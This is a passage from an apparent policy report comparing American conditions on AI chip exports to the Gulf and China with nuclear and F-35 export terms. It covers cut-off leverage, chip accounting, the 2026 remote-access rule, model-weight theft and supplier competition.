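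No public evidence contradicts them. But the defence news site TWZ argued that Washington doesn't need a switch, in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, because it can do similar damage by ending support:

- **Spare parts.** F-35 users don't own their own stocks. They share a worldwide pool that the main contractor manages, as GAO reported in 2019.
- **Repairs.** The makers seal many electronic units to protect their secrets, and customers have to send them to designated facilities.
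- **Mission data.** Before a flight, crews load files describing enemy radars and air defences, which the aircraft uses to find the route where it is hardest to detect. For most foreign customers, a US Air Force unit in the United States prepares these files. The customers pay for the work but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States.

Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that delays to American-controlled upgrades alone could ground a fleet.

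In fiscal year 2025, American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44 percent of the time, down from 67 percent in 2021, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Shortages of parts were among the main causes, which suggests that a foreign air force that received no parts at all would probably be unable to fly much of its fleet within months. Washington could also punish a customer by moving it down the queue for parts, and the customer would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

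Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said in February 2026 that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, breaking its software locks to install their own updates. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, replied that new software would not produce spare parts, and that Washington could respond to the attempt by withholding them. Israel has gone furthest towards independence. It negotiated the right to install its own software, operate outside the American support network and do major maintenance itself, but it still needs parts from abroad.

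Using this leverage would hurt the United States too. Two allies were publicly reconsidering their fighter plans when the Pentagon issued its denial, so even the suspicion of a cut-off can threaten sales. But a customer that has already bought the aircraft can't replace it quickly. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

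### What a supplier can withhold from a data centre

An installed AI chip needs electricity, cooling and software, but no fuel from its maker. If the United States stopped all exports to the UAE, the chips that G42 owns and runs in Abu Dhabi would still work the next day.

A kill switch would therefore add more leverage over a chip than over an F-35. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no such switch and should never have one. It argues that hackers could exploit a built-in control, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It published this statement after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in denying such features, but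 its point about hackers would apply even to a switch intended only for Washington.

Even without an off switch, the United States and its companies can still withhold five things. The times below are rough estimates, because there seems to be no public case of a supplier cutting off a large, government-backed AI cluster.

| What stops | When the buyer feels it | Possible substitutes | Main cost to the American side |
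|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leading American models | Minutes to days | Models that anyone can download, or Chinese services | Lost customers |
| Cloud operation by an American company | Hours to days | A local operator, after weeks or months of work | Lost income and stranded equipment |
| Software support | Months | Local engineers, for some of the work | Less trust in American software |
| Repairs and replacement chips | One to three years | Used chips, or parts from other servers | Lost service income |
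| The next generation of chips | One to three years | Chinese chips, if enough are available | Large lost sales |

The estimate for repairs depends on how often chips fail. Suppose G42 had installed all 35,000 chips it was allowed to buy in 2025 and could replace none of them. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year, about 30,000 would be left after three years, and at 10 percent, about 25,500. Broken switches or cooling equipment could idle some working chips, but G42 would still have a very large cluster.

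The leverage from software support is harder to judge. If the supplier withdrew it, existing programs would keep running, but the owner would miss security fixes and might have trouble with new kinds of models. A well-funded company could hire engineers to do part of this work, whereas few countries could make a sealed F-35 component.

Withholding the next generation of chips would hurt more each year as the installed ones fell behind. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to compete with American cloud providers in 2029, but it does little to stop an army from immediately misusing the chips it already has.

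The legal form of the buyer's access affects how quickly Washington can cut off supply. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the United States can revoke Saudi Arabia's licence for a specific product or user, and that the licence "may be ephemeral". The UAE's approved recipients have standing status under the regulations, so stopping their deliveries early would probably require a new rule.

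### An American-run data centre and an American-run enrichment plant

Running the service instead of selling the hardware gives the quickest leverage in the table. IFP recommends US-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies, because the operator can check customers, keep records of how they use the chips and revoke their access. It argues that direct sales end visibility and control once the hardware crosses a border. This slightly overstates the loss, since licences can require reports and Nvidia is extending its tracking tool, but neither reports nor tracking lets an American company shut out a user within the hour. According to IFP, American companies already operate more than a quarter of the AI data centres outside the United States.

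The reported "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia rests on the same idea, that the supplier's staff keep control of the machines.

While relations are good, the operator of a data centre can protect model weights well. SemiAnalysis recommends keeping them in secure storage that customers' software can't reach, and limiting how fast data can leave. The weights of an advanced model take up a few terabytes. Stealing three terabytes over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about four weeks, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying out a drive, so the operator also has to encrypt the weights and screen its staff.

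The two facilities would fail differently if the host government seized them:

- **The product.** An American cloud company could erase its model weights from abroad, or destroy the keys needed to read them. Nobody can delete enriched uranium, so the contractors would have to ship it out regularly.
- **The machines.** Saudi engineers could study captured centrifuges and perhaps learn to build more. Gulf engineers could not copy an advanced chip without a chip industry, but they could wipe the servers and run freely available models on them, possibly within weeks.

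American operators would therefore protect the models and control access to them, but they would only briefly prevent the host from gaining control of the computing power. The enrichment plant's host, by contrast, might struggle to run the captured machines but could gain lasting knowledge from them.

The leverage gained from having an American operator also depends on what that operator runs. Microsoft could withdraw its cloud service from G42's data centre, but Humain plans to run its own machines, which would leave no American operator to withdraw. Even if G42 became a "U.S. company", its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

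Leaving would also hurt the Americans. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described Microsoft as G42's biggest customer and expected the Gulf projects to relieve an American shortage of computing power. If American companies come to rely on computing power in Abu Dhabi, a President who orders them out will also be depriving American industry of it.

### Why buyers want less of it

Many buyers want to escape the dependence that reassures Washington. IFP observes that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency". In the same document, IFP recommends cloud services partly because they tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". Both statements are probably right, and a foreign government that read them together might look for a second supplier.

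Gulf governments are trying to reduce the imbalance without leaving the American system. Mohammed Soliman described the goal to EnterpriseAM as growing autonomy "that no single external power can fully gatekeep", built on open models, plentiful energy and investment. Emirati investors have bought stakes in American AI companies, and Core42 is expanding its computing sites in New York and Minneapolis. These ties give the Emirates leverage by making a cut-off more damaging for Washington, but they also give Washington leverage by putting Emirati property within reach of American courts and sanctions.

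Technical measures can ease some of the buyer's fears. Confidential computing, which IFP suggests offering to hesitant customers, protects data even while a chip is processing it. A Saudi hospital could use an American cloud without letting the operator read its patients' records. But the same protection would hide the work of a customer designing a weapon. Although the operator would still know who was renting the chips and how many, it would have to rely more on checking customers before they started.

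A compute deal could make the buyer's dependence easier to accept by specifying what would trigger a cut-off and in what order services would stop. Deliveries of new chips might stop first, then access to the leading models, then cloud services, with a longer grace period for hospitals and power grids. The UAE's nuclear agreement provides time to correct accidental violations. A buyer that knew the triggers would have less reason to prepare for an arbitrary cut-off, and Washington could apply a small penalty without threatening the whole relationship.

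Tarapur shows the limit of such a clause. India's main complaint was that the United States had changed its law 15 years after signing the agreement. American negotiators can promise a Gulf government that the United States won't do this again, but a later Congress could still pass a law overriding that promise.

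## Where chips behave unlike uranium or aircraft: small units, remote use and short lives

Reactors and fighter aircraft are sold in small numbers and stay in service for decades, and the supplier usually knows who is using them. AI chips are sold by the hundred thousand, can serve customers on another continent, and fall behind newer chips within a few years. Anyone who obtains a model trained on them can also copy it, which is impossible with uranium. Each of these differences weakens some of the conditions used in nuclear and arms deals, though a few make the supplier's job easier.

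### One percent of half a million chips

Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Chips and plutonium are both compact; 8 kilograms of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, and one kilogram of plutonium is not enough. Chips are useful in smaller numbers, because a thief who gets only half of what he wanted can make up for it by running them for twice as long.

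Suppose the UAE imports the reported 500,000 chips in a year and 1 percent go missing. One percent of the 50 F-35s it once hoped to buy is half an aircraft, but 1 percent of the chips is 5,000. By Nvidia's figures, a GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run achieves 35 percent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the missing chips deliver:

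5,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The best models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4, but training methods have also improved, so a developer who knew the newer methods could use those 5,000 chips to train a much better model than GPT-4.

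David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has argued that such losses would be easy to notice. In remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, unlike "diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", and that an auditor could count the server racks. ChinaTalk objects that the owner could replace the chips with dummies.

Checking serial numbers would be a better test, and inspectors wouldn't have to check them all. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 chips chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The IAEA also uses random sampling. The owner must not know in advance which chips will be checked, and inspectors need a reliable way to verify each chip's identity, such as the signed replies used in location checks.

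Chips are easier to account for than some nuclear material because inspectors can count them, which avoids measurement error. A large reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and may separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, which inspectors have to measure. A 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten "significant quantities", the International Atomic Energy Agency's term for roughly the amount needed to make one bomb.

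A large training run also needs many chips in one place. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power quoted by ChinaTalk, calculated that the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, so 5,000 similar chips would need about 10 megawatts and fast links between them. An installation that size is too big to hide in a basement, but it would not stand out in a country with many commercial data centres. Someone who only wants to run finished models can split the chips into fifty lots of 100 and keep them in different cities.

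No international body has set a significant quantity for chips. The nearest American equivalent is a threshold BIS adopted in November 2026, and it applies to chips that stay in their racks.

### Renting chips from another country

A Chinese company that can't buy a GB300 may be able to rent one abroad. Similarly, a utility can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium. But the enriched uranium has to cross the border as cargo, under a licence, whereas the company can download a trained model.

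For years, American export rules mostly did not restrict renting chips. BIS had been issuing guidance on cloud computing since 2009 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any controlled item to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Its 2023 rule on chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau did not expressly state whether this included renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

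The Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented servers in Indonesia to use about 2,300 Nvidia chips, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The contract was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found the Chinese customer. The US government has alleged that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Such companies have a strong reason to rent. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

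The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

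BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure the AI OVERWATCH Act also uses. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A GB300 scores at least 40,000 points (2,500 trillion operations a second × 16 bits), so 300 are enough to reach the threshold. Inspectors would have to check about 5,000 serial numbers to have a 95 percent chance of noticing the theft of 300 chips out of 500,000.

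An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among data centres it runs as a single system, because BIS adds them together. The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

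The rule relies heavily on customer checks. Before shipping, an exporter must find out how the data centre screens its customers and whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter must also warn the data centre that it will need permission to switch to a restricted use later, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

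The table applies the rule to some imaginary customers of a Gulf data centre. Other export rules might still require a licence.

| Customer | Licence needed under the remote-access rule? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company renting 100 GB300s | No, if all such customers together stay below the threshold |
| A Chinese-owned company renting 2,300 GB300s | Yes |
| A Dubai company renting 2,300 GB300s to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know |
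| A Chinese online shop using 2,300 GB300s only to recommend products | No, but the rule requires a report |
| The Emirati armed forces renting 2,300 GB300s | No |

Because the rule applies worldwide, it appears to cover G42. If so, it restores some of the limits on Chinese remote use that were in G42's earlier licences. But the rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so it does not stop a Gulf customer from using the chips for a purpose that Washington would oppose.

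The rule also does not require any promise from the host government. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter controls on chips. Some governments may cooperate anyway. Days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

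### Whether the remote-access rule will last

BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. It calls the control "a logical extension" of existing ones, and claims that its 2023 rule already covered exports to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power remotely. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable".

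A challenger could cite parts of the government's own record. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. When the Senate version was introduced in December 2025, a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies.

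The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control remote access to items whose use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

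The wording of the Remote Access Security Act matters because cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that selling computing power is not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow and recommends expanding it.

Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than 50 percent of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. This limit is much looser than the government's rule. An operator with 35,000 GB300s could rent 17,500 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but the government's rule would require a licence at about 300.

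### Cutting off a customer

Renting also gives the supplier control it never has over plutonium, because the operator can keep records and cut a customer off within seconds. A customer who has only rented chips would then have none to use.

This power has two limits. First, the operator has to want to use it. The Indonesian operator bought its chips for a particular Chinese customer, so it had little reason to scrutinize that customer. An American cloud company with government contracts and a reputation to protect has more to lose, although it also earns money from every customer it keeps.

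The second is timing. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, in case a machine fails. If the operator cuts off a customer on day 80 of a 90-day run, the customer may already have downloaded a copy from day 79 that is nearly as good as the finished model. American nuclear law includes a test of whether a supplier would have "timely warning" of a diversion, and the same test would be useful here. Monthly reports would be too slow for a run that takes three months. An operator that checks a customer before a large job starts and monitors the job while it runs has a much better chance of stopping the job in time.

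### How quickly a cluster falls behind

The four reactors at Barakah have a design life of 60 years, and American regulators have allowed some reactors to operate for up to 80. AI chips can keep working for years too, but the most powerful clusters soon leave them behind. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the leading clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues and a buyer adds no chips, after t years its cluster will have this share of the leader's power:

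1 / 2.5ᵗ

A cluster that starts out as powerful as the leading one therefore has 40 percent of the leader's computing power after one year, about 6 percent after three, and 1 percent after five.

A buyer that wants to compete has to keep adding computing power, which gives the supplier recurring leverage. To keep the same position relative to the leader, a company that installed 35,000 chips in 2025 would need the computing power of nearly 550,000 such chips by 2028. Newer chips are more powerful, so it would buy fewer than that, but it would still have to return to the Commerce Department every year or two. A reactor's owner also has to return for fuel, but it doesn't have to keep replacing the reactor with a much more powerful one.

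The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have the same problem. At 500,000 chips a year, installing the 2.5 million in Heim's estimate would take five years, and by then the first chips would be far behind the newest ones.

The danger from exported chips partly fades as they age if Washington mainly fears that another country will overtake American AI, because a cluster with 6 percent of the leader's computing power is unlikely to do so. The danger of misuse remains, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is still dangerous when better models exist. Old chips also work as fast as they did when they were new, and better methods let them achieve more. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, then after three years the same cluster can train a model that would have needed about 23 times as much computing power at the start.

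There is good evidence that older chips stay useful. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and four years later BIS still considers about 750 of them enough to require a licence. The Texas smuggling case also involved H100s, and buyers would hardly have taken such a risk for worthless chips. Since 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has spread the cost of its servers over six years. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of some servers' useful life from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These are accounting estimates, and a chip may work for longer than its owner expects.

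A security service that only wants to run a surveillance system may be content with the same chips for six years. Before Washington relies on repeat purchases to enforce a condition, it should check whether the buyer wants to train leading models.

Chips' short lives also create a disposal problem. If the UAE imports 500,000 chips a year and their owners replace them after five or six years, hundreds of thousands of used chips could leave its data centres every year from the early 2030s. They would be cheap, still useful, and less closely guarded than new ones. Nuclear agreements include terms for spent fuel from the start, and the UAE's allowed shipments to France and Britain. A compute deal could require owners to return old chips to the manufacturer or have an approved company destroy them. It could also require each old chip to be checked against the original delivery before its replacement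 is released.

### Copied model weights

Even a perfect count of chips would say nothing about copies of the models trained on them. Nuclear accountants check a plant's books with a simple calculation:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If someone secretly removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inventory should show an 8-kilogram shortfall, apart from measurement error, whereas copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall to find. A computer log might record the copying, but someone with enough control over the system could alter the log, and an inventory would not reveal the change.

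Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, which is also true of nuclear designs but not of nuclear material. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took copies of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Pakistan then needed years to find the parts, build the centrifuges and learn to run them, but someone who copies a model's weights can start using the model as soon as they have suitable chips.

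The best reason to think export controls can still limit the damage from a stolen model is that the thief needs chips to run it. That reason is good if he wants to serve millions of users, but weak if he only wants to run the model for himself. If the weights take up three terabytes and each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, 11 chips can hold them, and a few more can hold the working data. The 5,000 missing chips could hold about 450 copies of the weights. A batch of chips much too small to train a leading model can therefore be more than enough to run a stolen one.

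American rules now restrict model weights less than they did on paper in early 2025. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it removed the specific control on the weights of very large models, along with the clause that extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad (Holland & Knight). BIS had never enforced these controls, but their repeal means a compute deal has no ready-made rule on weights to build on. The new remote-access rule helps only indirectly, by restricting some of the computing power that a Chinese company would use to train or run a model.

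A right of return would not work for model weights. The United States can demand plutonium back and weigh what arrives, but a government that hands over a disk of weights may have kept another copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Requiring deletion would have the same weakness. A compute deal would therefore need to specify which models may be stored in the buyer's country before anyone sends them there.

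## Whether competition among suppliers wears conditions down

A buyer that dislikes a condition of a deal can threaten to buy from someone else. Exporters then warn their own government that a refusal will only hand the sale to a rival with looser conditions. Jensen Huang made this argument for Nvidia until he resigned as chief executive in November 2026. In April of that year he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

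The argument works only if four things are true:

1. A rival can supply a comparable product in the quantity the buyer wants.
2. The rival is willing to sell it to this buyer.
3. The rival would attach fewer conditions.
4. By selling, the United States keeps influence that it would otherwise lose.

### Armed drones and commercial satellites

Armed drones best fit the argument that competition among suppliers wears conditions down. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting governments founded in 1987, asks its members to refuse nearly all sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For years the United States therefore sold armed drones only to a few close allies, such as Britain, and turned Gulf governments away. China, which doesn't belong to the group, sold armed drones to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt and Jordan, and seems to have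 asked little about their use. UN investigators later found that Chinese-made drones from the UAE were being used in combat in Libya despite an arms embargo.

The first Trump administration cited this competition when it eased its drone policy in 2018. In July 2020 it stopped applying the near-ban to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which exempted the best-known American models. It offered some to the UAE that November. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further, deciding to review large drones as aircraft instead of missiles.

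It is less clear that selling drones preserves influence. Saudi Arabia ordered large armed drones from Turkey in 2023, after Washington had loosened its rules, so the policy change didn't win back every customer. But the Gulf states that bought Chinese drones kept buying American aircraft and missiles. The United States kept these partners, though it lost sales and probably some knowledge of how they used drones.

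In the satellite market, American manufacturers faced competition from allied countries. Foreign manufacturers responded to the 1998 satellite law by building a supply chain without the United States, as Todd Tiahrt writes in Townhall. They advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, named after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern American weapons exports. Satellites without American parts didn't require an American licence, even for launch on a Chinese rocket. It is hard to say how much business American manufacturers lost because of the law, since the telecoms market crashed soon afterwards and European companies were improving anyway.

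Competition led Congress to let the President relax these controls for friendly customers in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013. Congress kept the ban on exports to China, the country that had prompted the controls.

An "ITAR-free" AI chip would be harder to make than an "ITAR-free" satellite, which only required replacing American components. Because of the foreign direct product rule, a chip company would have to remove American technology from the whole factory, as Huawei and its suppliers are trying to do.

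### Reactors for Saudi Arabia

The United States has rivals in supplying reactors. Russia was building about 20 reactors abroad in the mid-2020s, far more than any other exporter. Giamo (2025), in *U.S.–Saudi Joint Declaration Opens New Opportunities for U.S. Nuclear Energy Exports*, notes that all four bidders for the first Saudi plant, at Duwaiheen, are state-owned companies. He argues that American companies need federal help to compete with them, and that they couldn't compete for the contract without a 123 agreement.

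The United States has more influence over some of the four bidders than others. South Korea's main export reactor is derived from an American design, so the United States has had a say over where it goes. Russia, China and France are more independent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines require them to insist on comprehensive safeguards when they sell a reactor, but not on the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment. For reactors, then, the United States was asking for more than its rivals were required to ask for.

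The Arms Control Association notes that Russia and China both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear projects, but that neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. No offer from either appears to be public. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which discourages such sales. They also have a commercial reason to hold back. Russia's Rosatom prefers reactor contracts that include fuel for the life of the plant, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of that fuel.

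So Washington was not matching any known offer when it agreed to study a Saudi enrichment plant. It may have made the concession to win reactor contracts. The Arms Control Association thinks the administration wanted to secure business for American companies, which a framework announced in November 2025 called the kingdom's "partners of choice". If so, suppliers were competing over reactors, and the United States responded by offering a more dangerous technology that its rivals had not supplied.

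Looser terms may not win a supplier the contract. India got the loosest terms of any American partner but has yet to buy an American reactor under them. The UAE accepted the strictest terms and had four Korean reactors running within 15 years.

### What Huawei can export

Huawei is the AI chip rival that American officials worry about most. Tiahrt writes, without giving a source, that it shipped 572,000 AI chips inside China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei still can't make enough chips to meet demand at home and recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

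Huawei's foreign bids are tiny compared with the chip sales the US has approved. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) puts the company's offer to Egypt at 2,008 chips. In a single approval, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy more than 17 times as many chips from Nvidia, each much more powerful than Huawei's.

The State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. But elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public sign that the companies had agreed to take part or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. The Egyptian government was in no hurry to choose, and was discussing data centres with a group of American developers while China's president was visiting Cairo.

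Malaysia may become the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. It was leaning towards Huawei chips for a government AI project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over its national data, so worry about depending on America probably helps Huawei.

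The chip Malaysia was considering, the Ascend 910C, is one of Huawei's older models. Outside estimates put its speed at about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly a third of an Nvidia GB300's speed. To match the 35,000 GB300s that G42 was allowed to buy, Huawei would have to supply about 110,000 910Cs, which would also need more electricity and more work to connect. Huawei could supply that many only by making its Chinese customers wait.

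Huawei's terms are also not as free of American conditions as they look, given the Commerce Department's warning about using its chips.

For now, Huawei can compete for small government projects but not for a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi. This could change, as Huawei plans to sell its next chip in 2027 and another in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. Washington would do better to watch how many chips Huawei delivers abroad than how many it announces.

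### Promotion and restriction at the same time

The Trump administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 in response to Chinese competition. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures for foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it selects with finance, faster export licences and diplomacy.

The money is limited. By IFP's count, the two likely lenders can provide about $305 billion over six years, which also has to cover roads, power plants and mines. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest more than twice that amount in AI in 2026 alone. The programme also started slowly, as the Commerce Department was months late on its October 2025 deadline to ask companies for proposals.

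IFP sees a contradiction in the programme's aims. Washington wants to win over countries such as Brazil and Indonesia before China does, but these countries may see a long-term partnership as coercion and want to keep dealing with both sides. IFP recommends concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Announcing security conditions at the start would also spare exporters unexpected costs if export controls tighten later.

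BIS tightened its rules in November 2026 by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. This made it harder to sell chips to two of the countries that IFP wanted to court, and to Malaysia, where Huawei had its best chance. BIS made an exception for American companies that own or use the chips there, if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule therefore pushes these countries towards American-run data centres instead of shutting them out.

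The administration tightened its conditions where a rival was bidding because it feared smuggling more than it feared competition from Huawei. If competition wore conditions down, we would expect it to have loosened them there.

### The H200 sales to China

Washington had moved the other way in December 2025, when President Trump allowed some H200 sales to China after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but now judges each application on its merits.

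The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- The sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity they need.
- The total computing power of that model sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- No military or intelligence user will get the chips, including over a network.
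- A buyer that rents the chips out will not pass on model weights trained on them to users the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The last condition resembles the consent that nuclear agreements require for plutonium, and a compute deal could copy it. But most of the rule's firm checks protect American supply or confirm the chip's speed. The exporter shows who will use the chips mainly by passing on the Chinese buyer's own description of how it screens customers.

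The rule doesn't mention the government's share of the revenue. Trump had announced that the government would take 25 percent, which FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called a "pay-to-play scheme". Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for laboratory testing on their way to China.

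Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The industry argues that foreign sales pay for research, and that customers who build on American chips will find it hard to switch suppliers. Tiahrt adds that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips.

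Opponents say the sales help China where it is weakest. FDD noted that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the best Nvidia chip then allowed in China, and that DeepSeek had said a shortage of computing power was holding it back. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records showing that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. Former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

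Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China by May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

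This complicates the industry's case. Huawei's sales rose quickly in the same months that Washington reopened the market, so American controls can't be the only cause of the increase. Beijing was also protecting Huawei from Nvidia. As long as Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, an H200 sold in China probably adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

The argument about keeping customers dependent is stronger, but it doesn't clearly favour selling. In 2026, four years after the first controls, leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips, partly because they could smuggle or rent them. The Chinese government was trying to end this dependence regardless of US policy.

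The administration only partly acted on the competition argument. It never granted Nvidia's request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Competition and other motives

Governments relax conditions for many reasons, and a rival supplier is a convenient one to give in public.

| Condition | Could a rival supply the goods? | What the United States did | What best explains it |
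|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ban on armed drones | Yes, and China did | Loosened it from 2018 | Competition |
| Satellite controls of 1998 | Yes, European companies did | Relaxed them, except for China | Competition from allies |
| Comprehensive safeguards for India | Yes, but the same rule bound the other main suppliers | Led the campaign to waive it | A strategic partnership |
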